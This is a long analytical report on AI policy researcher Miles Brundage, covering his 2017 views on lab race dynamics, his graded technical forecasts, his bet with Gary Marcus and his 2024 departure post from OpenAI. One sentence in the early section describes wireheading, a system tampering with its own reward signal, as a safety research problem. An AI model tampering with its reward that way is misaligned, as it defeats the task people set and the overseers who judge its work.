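# Miles Brundage on readiness for advanced AI: his 2017 expectations and his 2024 warning on leaving OpenAI

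## What Brundage expected of AI labs and governments in 2017

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, and later at OpenAI. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that neither the leading AI companies nor the rest of the world was ready for AI able to do most of what people do. In a June 2017 interview, before he joined OpenAI, he described what he expected of leading AI companies and governments.

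80,000 Hours announced the interview that month as the first episode of a podcast, in *80,000 Hours articles aimed at the EA community* (2017). 80,000 Hours advises people on careers in which they might do a lot of good. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort help most. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), Robert Wiblin introduced Brundage as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington and had moved to AI because he thought it more neglected and potentially very important. He had recently joined FHI and was still finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology. A day after the interview, 80,000 Hours published his companion piece, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*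 (2017). The guide was meant to bring more people into AI strategy, according to *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)*.

Few people worked on the dangers of superhuman AI in 2016. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated that organisations working explicitly on those dangers spent about $6.6 million that year, up from $1.75 million in 2014. Most of the growth went to technical research. Budgets for AI strategy rose by only about 20% in 2016, and the only large group doing that work was FHI, together with an affiliated research centre. Farquhar estimated that Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers and that OpenAI had between 0.5 and 1.5. He left out near-term AI policy, which employed more people, and warned that the industry figures were very rough.

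AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system able to do most or all of the tasks people can do; OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. AI strategy is the part of AI policy that studies the largest long-term questions, such as whether control of advanced AI should be concentrated or spread widely. Race dynamics are competition between companies or countries that rewards cutting back on safety to stay ahead. A frontier lab is a company developing the most capable general AI models of its time. In 2017 Brundage used the phrase "top organizations" instead. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, applied "frontier" to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and this report follows that usage.

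### Why would a competitor use the safety methods?

Brundage thought that technical safety research was starting to work. Researchers had made progress on specific failures, such as wireheading (a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task) and value misalignment (a system pursues something other than what people want). Far less effort had gone into working out what would make competing companies and countries use safety methods, if those methods existed.

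Brundage told Wiblin that a developer can make a system more capable by adding hardware, data, sensors and means of acting on the world before anyone understands its "full behavioral envelope", the range of things it might do. If precautions slow the system down or weaken it, a developer that fears losing its lead has a reason to skimp on them. Brundage said this loss of speed or capability might turn out to be significant.

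Brundage thought his remedy had to be "incentive compatible", an economist's term meaning that each participant does the right thing because it is also in their interest. Asking developers to act wholly against their interests would fail, he thought, particularly where they saw AI as a matter of military protection. He therefore sketched a kind of club that would give AI developers a reason to accept safety monitoring. They would agree that anyone who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power had to submit to the monitoring and follow certain best practices.

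An obvious gap in the sketch is that a club like this can discipline a developer only if the developer needs what the club provides. A company with its own chips and ideas loses little by staying outside, and the company furthest ahead, whose precautions matter most, needs the others least. Brundage did not say who would do the monitoring or what would happen to a member that cheated. He told Wiblin twice that the example was not fully worked out, and offered it as one of a class of proposals he wanted to see more of. He had also begun a paper on "verifiable and enforceable agreements in AI safety", according to FHI's update for that quarter.

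### The race model, and his reason for being more hopeful

To illustrate the incentive to skimp on safety, Brundage pointed to a game theory paper by colleagues at FHI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

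How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing to a rival. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that event it has only made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), which every team chooses unless μ is at least as large as *en*, in which case they all choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity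 means less safety. If capability matters very little compared with risk-taking (μ close to 0), the teams take almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, where the widest possible gap in capability is just enough to offset the whole cost of complete safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

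| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The result that surprised them was that knowledge makes things worse. The safest teams are the ones with no idea who is ahead.

Brundage told Wiblin that the paper gave a rather stark version of an arms race and that there were reasons for more optimism, because it examined "only a certain set of assumptions, as with any model". That reason is weak on its own, since it would apply equally to an overly optimistic model, and he did not say which assumption he rejected. Other parts of the interview suggest some possibilities. He thought computing power and talent were concentrated in a fairly small number of organisations, which keeps *n* low. He also hoped for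 safety measures that add little computational or other overhead. In the model, reducing the overhead of safety has the same effect as raising μ. For two fully hostile teams that each know their own strength, halving that overhead lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%.

He also thought the leaders might coordinate, whereas the teams in the game choose alone. Here he was closer to the paper than his remark implies. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging teams into joint projects, and making agreements that would move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. Their result about information conflicts somewhat with Brundage's wish for developers to inspect one another's safety procedures, because an inspection could easily reveal who is ahead. But an agreement that nobody can check does little good, and they conceded in a footnote that secrecy hinders trust.

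Later papers differ on how bleak the outlook is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that a firm that cuts safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same. The outcome in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker than in the 2013 game, because players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is closer to Brundage's view. It argues that people overestimate the prize, that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that a developer or country that counts the risks properly will find racing against its own interest.

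### Six expectations that events can test

Brundage told Wiblin that it is "very difficult to predict with any high confidence" what will happen in AI and when, and that his work aimed to find out what was plausible. He still made several claims about the future that were specific enough to check, some much firmer than others.

Brundage expected AI policy work to move from principles to specific proposals, formal models and good white papers "over the next few years", though he also called this an "opportunity", so the prediction was partly a hope. He thought AI policy was where technical safety had been a few years earlier, when Nick Bostrom had identified the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) but nobody yet had a research agenda. The field had the Asilomar principles but nothing "super actionable". AI researchers and others had drawn up the principles at a conference in California earlier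 in 2017, and included a warning against arms races. When Wiblin asked whether people would follow them, Brundage said there was a gap between such abstract principles and any step a person could take.

(b) Brundage expected jobs in AI policy to multiply. He called the field a growth area "for sure" and did not think the growth would stop. He expected posts at the labs to remain competitive, with "a little bit of slackening" as the labs built larger teams. He again cited the history of technical safety. About three years earlier, students had worried that there would be no jobs in that field, but top labs were now hiring. DeepMind was advertising for a policy researcher at the time, and he urged suitable listeners to apply.

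(c) A few organisations would stay ahead. Brundage saw "pretty much no chance" of "some random person" surprising the top organisations by outcompeting them. This is his most confident statement in the interview, but it rules out only a lone inventor, not a well-funded new company. He also remarked that many of the places he was recommending had not existed five years before.

(d) Leading developers could coordinate on caution. Brundage had in mind a small number of companies, nonprofits and countries that would go carefully "in the later stages of development" and leave time for "mutual vetting of safety procedures". He did not imagine them postponing AI across society for long. He thought that less burdensome safety measures would make an agreement easier to reach, and that an agreement would help developers adopt more burdensome ones. This is the weakest of the six as a forecast, because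 he said only that it was "possible to imagine" such coordination.

(e) Brundage expected the spread of AI to bring "a steady increase in the floor of the skill level" of bad actors, meaning that those with little money, data or computing power could do more. He had recently run a workshop on the subject, attended by people from some of the AI developers, and was writing a report on it. His examples included consumer drones, which the Islamic State group was already using as weapons with little or no autonomy, and automated hacking, for which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had held a contest. He had not decided whom to fear most. States and corporations have the greatest resources but sometimes have to answer to citizens or stakeholders, while rogue individuals lack both the resources and the accountability.

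(f) Legislatures would take up the longer-term questions. Members of the US Congress had just announced an AI caucus with a particular interest in the future of work, and Brundage expected such bodies to discuss the issues he cared about "over time". He set no deadline and predicted only discussion, which is easier to achieve than legislation.

### What he thought of labs and governments

Brundage spoke warmly of the labs, telling Wiblin there was "a lot of reason to think that these organizations are playing a positive role". He pointed out that people at Google Brain and OpenAI had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned general worries into research tasks, and that people at DeepMind had called for more safety work and published on it early. This evidence concerns research and advocacy, not how a lab would behave if caution meant letting a rival go first, which was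 the situation his own argument identified as dangerous. In 2017 the labs had not yet faced that situation, so he could think well of them and still worry about racing.

Brundage thought governments should have staff who know something about AI, can deal with a crisis if one comes, and can think carefully about effects on employment. He considered this an easy gain. The US government was some way from it. The White House had published a report on AI in 2016 after four workshops with outside experts, but by June 2017 the new administration had not nominated a director for the office that wrote it. Brundage saw "not a lot of institution building" in governments generally.

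The hard question was whether governments should lead. Brundage expected countries to see AI increasingly as a matter of national security, and he feared that a government that stepped in to speed up its national effort would make the race worse. He wanted those working on long-term policy to find "a more collaborative approach", but admitted that it was not very clear how to get there. His two positions are harder to reconcile than he acknowledged, because the officials who understand AI best will also be the first to see its military value. He did not explain how a state could acquire the knowledge without the motive to race.

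### What he left open

Brundage gave no date for AGI in the interview. Other people at FHI had just helped to survey hundreds of AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, but he did not adopt that estimate or offer his own. He had assigned probabilities to narrower technical forecasts in January 2017. He described what readiness for AGI would require and thought some of it achievable, but he did not forecast that labs or governments would be ready, by any date.

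The phrase "desperate need" in the episode's title came from 80,000 Hours, which first released the episode as "The world desperately needs AI strategists. Here's how to become one." Brundage's own wording was much more measured. He admitted to "a slight bias" towards thinking that direct work on AI needed more attention, and told listeners to discount it because he wanted help with his own problems.

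The written guide goes further than the interview on timing, but 80,000 Hours has since edited the text, which now lists publications from 2018 and 2022. It also recommends only certain kinds of role at DeepMind and OpenAI, such as safety and policy posts, but that restriction may well have been added after 2017. In a passage that looks original, Brundage writes that it will "likely be years" before putting long-term AI policy into practice, as opposed to researching it, becomes especially critical. The same section describes a United Nations centre on AI as "currently launching", which fits 2017 and not the later revisions. He therefore suggested that people without clear credentials in long-term AI issues spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience before aiming for the best possible organisation.

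Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme, took a similar view in a September 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that there was "a wide consensus" against proposing concrete policy too early, apart from a few robust recommendations. He said nobody knew whether a national AI lab was a good idea or whether the law should impose strict liability for AI accidents, and that a bad law is hard to reverse. Flynn wanted researchers to answer the strategic questions first, while everyone else built careers that would let them act quickly afterwards. Brundage had commented on a draft, though Flynn noted that this was not an endorsement.

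One reader who claimed an inside view of policymaking objected in the comments. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, think tanks in Washington were hiring, and policymakers would not wait for the research to finish. The reader argued that if the strategists held back, the result would be "less considered policy", written by people who cared less about getting it right.

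## The forecasts to which Brundage attached numbers

In January 2017, five months before the interview, Brundage published a list of AI forecasts on his website and gave each one a probability. They all concerned technical progress, so they are evidence of how well he judged the speed of AI development, but not of how well he judged what labs and governments would do, which he discussed with Wiblin. He noticed this gap and suggested that people make similar forecasts about AI's effects on society.

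A year later he graded the list in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). Eleven forecasts counted:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| An AI matches a 2016 system's Atari score using 5% of the data | 70% | True |
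| An AI scores over 120% of human level on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | 70% | False |
| An AI scores over 120% of human level on DeepMind's Labyrinth tasks | 60% | True |
| No human-level or superintelligent AI | 95% | True |
| No human defeats AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in a five-game match | 90% | True |
| "Really impressive" progress in transfer learning (reusing on one task what a system learned on another) | 70% | False |
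| Speech recognition beats the average human on most benchmarks | 60% | False |
| One of the top three programs in the annual StarCraft tournament uses deep learning | 60% | False |

Brundage graded some doubtful cases against himself. The fourth-placed program in the StarCraft tournament used deep learning, and researchers had made progress on parts of the game, so he could have graded that forecast "true" on a looser reading of his wording. He did not count a 2016 system that had passed 120% on *Montezuma's Revenge* in a single run but could not repeat it reliably. For transfer learning, he asked Sebastian Ruder, a specialist, who saw significant progress but no single achievement that experts would agree on.

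### Atari scores and the computing power behind them

Brundage had thought hardest about Atari. Researchers commonly tested AI systems on a set of 57 Atari games and converted each score to a human scale. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) explain in *Rainbow* that 0% is random play and 100% is the average score of a human expert. They prefer the median across games to the mean, because a few games where scores can be orders of magnitude above the human level dominate the mean.

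In early 2016 Brundage plotted the best published scores over time and extended the trend both as a straight line and as an exponential curve. He assumed that future scores would fall between the two, which gave a median of 190% to 250% for the end of 2016. The scores in two DeepMind papers fell near the bottom and top of that range. He used the same method for 2017, when a median of 300% to 500% covered both linear growth and one plausible rate of exponential growth, while 400% to 500% required exponential growth. For the mean, where the best score so far was 877%, he gave the wide range in the table. He called these simple extrapolations and noted that serious ones would have error bars.

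Ape-X, a DeepMind system announced shortly before Brundage wrote the review, settled both median forecasts with a score of 434%. It runs hundreds of copies of a game at once and sends the most useful experience to a single learning program. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ape-X used 376 processor cores, one graphics chip and 22.8 billion frames of play for each game. Among systems with resources comparable to those of earlier papers, the best median he knew of was Rainbow's 223%. Rainbow used one graphics chip and 200 million frames, less than a hundredth as many as Ape-X.

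Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage grade the forecasts, told him that if systems had to use equal computing power, the answer to all three score forecasts would be no. He thought the comparison was partly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He also acknowledged that getting such methods to work across many machines is an achievement.

"True" is still the right grade because Brundage's forecasts set no limit on computing power, and how much labs are willing to spend also matters when predicting what AI will be able to do. But he based his trend on much smaller experiments, and the median reached his range only because a lab used over a hundred times more data. The forecasts are therefore poor evidence that he could predict improvements in the methods.

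### The Brier score

Brundage summed up his accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. His 80% forecast came true, so it adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A 70% forecast that failed adds 0.7² = 0.49. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Brundage reported a score of 0.22, "slightly better than chance but not great". The 12 terms in his printed formula add up to 2.6825, for an average of 0.2235, but they include one he had said he would not count. It came from a sub-forecast, to which he gave 60%, that either of two particular techniques would contribute to the breakthrough in transfer learning. He meant to exclude it because it depended on the breakthrough happening. Without its 0.36, the score is 2.3225/11 = 0.211, a little better than he reported.

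That score beats 0.25. It also beats the 0.231 that someone would get by giving every forecast a probability of 7/11, the share that came true, though nobody could have known that share in advance. But Brundage called the forecast that there would be no human-level AI a "freebie". Without it, his score worsens to 0.232, only very slightly better than the 0.24 that the same constant-probability method gets on the remaining ten.

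His score is also fragile. If the StarCraft program with deep learning had finished one place higher, his score would have been 0.193. If Bellemare's condition of equal computing power had applied, the three Atari score forecasts would have failed and his score would have been 0.302, clearly worse than assigning 50% to every forecast.

Eleven forecasts are enough to rule out gross overconfidence but not much else. Brundage's probabilities implied that between seven and eight would come true, and seven did. If those probabilities had been exactly right and the outcomes independent, his expected score would have been 0.193, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. His result fits a well-calibrated forecaster, but also one with little skill. The outcomes were not independent, since a single Atari result settled two of them. All three forecasts he gave at least 80% came true, but only four of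 the eight he gave 60% or 70% did, as many as coin tosses would get right on average. Nobody else had answered the same questions, so he could not tell whether they were hard.

### What he learned from his misses

Every miss overestimated short-term progress. Brundage pointed out that this was partly because of how he had worded the forecasts, since a forecast that AI will exceed 120% on a game, with no upper limit, can fail only by being too optimistic. But he accepted that some of the misses were real errors. On speech recognition and *Montezuma's Revenge*, he had deferred to a few experts who were optimistic about AI. He suspected he met many such people because he spent his time among those worried about AI's effects on society, some of whom were worried because they thought progress was fast, so he resolved to seek out sceptics.

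Brundage's forecasts based on trend lines were more accurate than those based on his impressions. Transfer learning was a popular subject in 2016, and he took the excitement as a sign that results were near. He later concluded that researchers also crowd into a subject because it is difficult and interesting. His forecasts were also more accurate for Atari, which he knew well, than for speech recognition, where he had less knowledge.

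Brundage was reluctant to correct too far towards caution because he thought it more dangerous to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. He also argued that most of the things people should do if they expect fast progress are "pretty robustly beneficial". His examples were more research on safety, ethics and policy, and better social safety nets. This argument is convincing for research, which costs little if progress turns out to be slow, but less so for measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a restrictive law passed too early. Brundage conceded that there were exceptions. The argument also gives no reason to state a higher probability, since a forecaster can say 50% and still recommend preparing for the event.

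Later forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected less than happened. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

### The StarCraft forecast left open

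The review left one forecast unresolved. Brundage had given a 50% chance that by the end of 2018 an AI system would beat a professional player of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game. He had since turned the forecast into a bet.

The forecast came true less than three weeks before its deadline. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018, according to Synced (2019), an AI news site. A week later, on 19 December, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind didn't announce the results until 24 January 2019, in *AlphaStar* (2019), so the forecast would have appeared false on New Year's Day.

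TLO's defeat is weak evidence, because he did not play his usual alien race (the game has three) and rated himself "not pro level" with the one he used. MaNa's is much stronger, because DeepMind ranked him among the ten best players of the race he used. Scientific American reported that critics still argued the matches were unfair. AlphaStar could observe everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around, and MaNa later beat a prototype that also had to use a camera. But Brundage had set no conditions about fairness and had admitted that such a match could take many forms, so the forecast was right as he worded it. It is little evidence of his skill, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the sum whatever happens. Including it moves his score from 0.211 to 0.214.

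### The bet with Gary Marcus

On 30 December 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI, Brundage made a much bolder forecast. Gary Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
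2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, to the standard of the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
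7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow "little or no human involvement". Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must do at least one of those three even if it does all the others. A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will decide what was technically feasible at a modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. A single system need not do all the tasks, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

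If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. At 10 to 1 odds, someone betting for money should take Brundage's side only if they think it has more than a 91% chance of winning. But both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem, although according to the announcement they reflect his "strong confidence". If he did give himself a 91% chance and loses, the forecast would score 0.83, far worse than any of his misses in 2017. In an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance.

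At the end of 2025, Brundage was well behind. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a writer who evaluates such forecasts every year thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task, but fewer than four of the ten tasks overall. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Marcus has a stake in the count, and his estimate already looks too low.

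Task 10 is probably the closest to done. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day. The bet requires more routine work, translating 20 published papers whose background is already in a formal library or could easily be added to one, but all 20 translations must succeed.

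The same proof is the best evidence so far on task 9. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work extensively over several months and that AI could not have done it alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also says researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. By these accounts, the proof fails the condition of little or no human involvement, and judges would also have to decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery. But AI may soon need less human help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

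Whether AI can do Task 6 depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports success on very large software projects whose results are easy to check, but a non-expert's plain-language description often doesn't make checking easy. The writing tasks look further off. In *hurtling through 2026*, an August check of one forecaster's predictions, two AI models agreed that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a story game as good as the best human ones.

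Brundage thus has about 13 months left and needs nearly everything to go right. The terms also cover areas where he was weak as a forecaster in 2017. "Pulitzer-calibre" is as much a matter of taste as "really impressive", and there is no trend line to extend for screenplays.

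## The October 2024 departure post and how it differs from 2017

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report on bad actors that Brundage had been writing in 2017. It covered how attackers might use AI within five years against computer systems, in the physical world (with drones, for example) and in politics. They suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. They called race dynamics "real, important, and urgent" but left them out of scope. Brundage recalled in Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018) that people began using AI to swap faces in pornographic videos while the team was writing the report, and that the team added something about it.

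He joined OpenAI later that year as a research scientist on its policy team, according to his biography at Weights & Biases, a software company. He later led policy research and then became Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and with driving the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's test results, limits and risks.

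In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the full version because people might misuse it. That day Brundage and two colleagues recorded the 80,000 Hours episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI concerns "super overblown" and admitted he had helped spread it. He thought the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change, and that the same steps, such as connecting labs and managing computing power, might help with both kinds of concern.

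### Why he left

Brundage published his post on 23 October 2024, two days before his last day at OpenAI. He gave three reasons for leaving, which he found hard to rank. One was that he had too little time for research he thought important and too little freedom to publish it. OpenAI's publications now drew so much scrutiny that he could not write on every subject he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and had helped write OpenAI's own policies, but the limits had "become too much" for him.

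He also wanted to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. In his last role he had begun to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to handle more powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought the company lacked, and he expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside.

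Brundage was not yet fully independent of OpenAI when he wrote the post. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was among those who commented on drafts. The company had also offered funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones for his next project, and he had not decided whether to accept. The post's praise of OpenAI therefore deserves somewhat less weight, and its criticisms of the industry perhaps a little more.

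### Not ready, but perhaps on track

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He distinguished being ready now from being on track, meaning likely to be ready by the time it matters.

He did not say whether OpenAI or the world was on track. He thought that depended on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, what AI turned out to be capable of and how hard it was to make safe. He saw recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he would be working on AI policy for the rest of his career. That remark suggests some pessimism, though someone who sees governing AI as permanent work could say the same while expecting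 things to go well.

Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, was more outspoken when he resigned in May 2024. "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there," he wrote, as quoted in NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, a CNBC report on Brundage's departure. Leike's complaint is more serious than anything Brundage wrote about OpenAI in his post, because it concerns the company's direction and not just its state at the time.

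OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. He did not explain why the company dissolved it. The economists, who had been part of the team until recently, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage was handing some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building the Mission Alignment team.

Brundage still advised most people to work at OpenAI if they could. He particularly recommended working in safety and security, or taking a research or product job and using its influence to make the technology safer. He argued that regulation left a great deal for the people at the company to decide. In a farewell message, which the journalist Garrison Lovely reprinted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he told colleagues they had an obligation to speak up, even when it was hard.

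The people this argument relies on had been leaving OpenAI. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of extremely powerful AI had left within several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company.

### Labs, governments and proposals

In 2017 Brundage saw a lot of reason to think the labs were playing a positive role. In 2024 he wrote that companies and governments would not necessarily give safety and security enough attention by default. What is good for a company can differ from what is good for society. A careful company also finds it hard to prove that it is careful, so its rivals assume it is cutting corners, or will do so later, and cut corners themselves. He accepted that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, but thought it "irresponsible" to assume they were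 enough, particularly for risks that are new, ambiguous, or unlikely but enormous.

Brundage said his 2024 warning was not specifically about OpenAI. His opinion of the labs had changed less than the contrast with 2017 suggests, since he already feared then that they would skimp on safety, and in 2024 he still praised OpenAI's growing investment in it. His remedy had changed more, from the club he described to Wiblin, which depended on developers wanting to join, to regulation that would change their incentives.

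The two texts are closer on the role of governments than they seem. In 2017 Brundage warned against rushing into government-led AI development. In 2024 he wrote that policymakers "need to act more urgently". He wanted Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees AI chip exports. He thought there was little time to set up entirely new institutions, so he was looking for what governments could do under existing law and for ways to influence how the European Union applied its AI Act.

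But in 2017 he had feared that a government would speed up its national AI effort, and in 2024 he still thought that racing a rival country was an especially bad idea. More money for those two bodies would give the government more people who understood AI, which he had called an easy gain in 2017. He still hadn't decided whether governments should lead, and listed as an open question which options were worth considering, from nationalising AI research to leaving companies alone. The main change was in timing, since in 2017 he had thought it would probably be years before putting long-term policy into practice became critical, and now he thought governments were late.

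In 2017 Brundage had hoped for specific proposals, but by 2024 he was complaining about their quality. He wrote that many of the ideas in circulation, especially those about international competition, were bad or "too vague to be confidently judged". His example of a vague one was a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory that many countries share. His own earlier idea of a club had been no more definite. In 2024 he also suggested that several countries might each hold a veto over large uses of computing power, though he conceded that this could be difficult to carry out. He thought that some good ideas already existed and needed only more awareness or political will, so he planned to do advocacy as well as research.

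### What stayed the same

Brundage worried about race dynamics as much as before. He wrote that if democracies set out to race autocracies, they would make it more likely that developers cut corners and that someone attacked Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He wanted Western countries to find a way to develop AI that others would not see as a threat to their safety or to the stability of their regimes, though he knew many people would find this naive.

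He also still wanted rivals to be able to check one another's safety. In 2017 he had imagined "mutual vetting", without saying how a company could allow inspections and still keep its secrets. In 2024 he made that a research question, asking how a company can show that its AI is safe while protecting information that is valuable or could be misused. He noted that the same difficulty is a major barrier to arms control agreements, a subject he had told Wiblin was "not our strong suit" in the AI safety and policy community. A solution might also let rivals inspect one another without learning who is ahead, since that knowledge was the danger in the race model.

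Brundage's 2017 club offered access to computing power as part of the reward for joining, and computing power remained central to his thinking in 2024. He quoted a paper he had worked on that describes computing hardware as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and its supply chain as extremely concentrated. These properties partly fix the club's main weakness, because even the leading developer needs chips and few suppliers can make them. Brundage still had not settled who should control the supply.

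Brundage's hope for coordination in 2017 depended partly on there being few leading organisations, but in 2024 he expected dozens of companies to have dangerous systems soon. He did not remark on this change. An agreement to prevent catastrophes would have to cover all of these companies, including those not competing for first place.

### The change of mind he announced

Brundage wrote that he had once told effective altruists that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies hardly depend on exactly when AI reaches a given ability. He had argued much the same in his review of his 2017 forecasts. By 2024 he had concluded that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. He gave COVID and the many pandemic warnings that preceded it as an example.

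Brundage still thought, as before, that many policies were worthwhile whatever the date, but he now wanted forecasts that would persuade politicians to act. That gives forecasters a motive to make the danger look close. He partly guarded against this by asking for measurements of AI capabilities, and extrapolations from them, that would show urgency "truthfully and persuasively". He had also done best in 2017 when he extended measured trends. He thought leaving industry would help too, because people often dismissed warnings from AI companies as hype.

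Brundage wrote that policy might still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous, so he wanted to study why people had treated some dangers as urgent and not others. His examples included the rise of Hitler and climate change.

### Claims that events can check

Brundage attached no probabilities to his expectations in the post, unlike in January 2017, but several are specific enough to test:

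1. Dozens of companies will have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within the "next few years at most".
2. Western countries will "very likely" stay substantially ahead of China in AI.
3. The gap between free and paid AI will probably grow, unless someone acts to prevent it.

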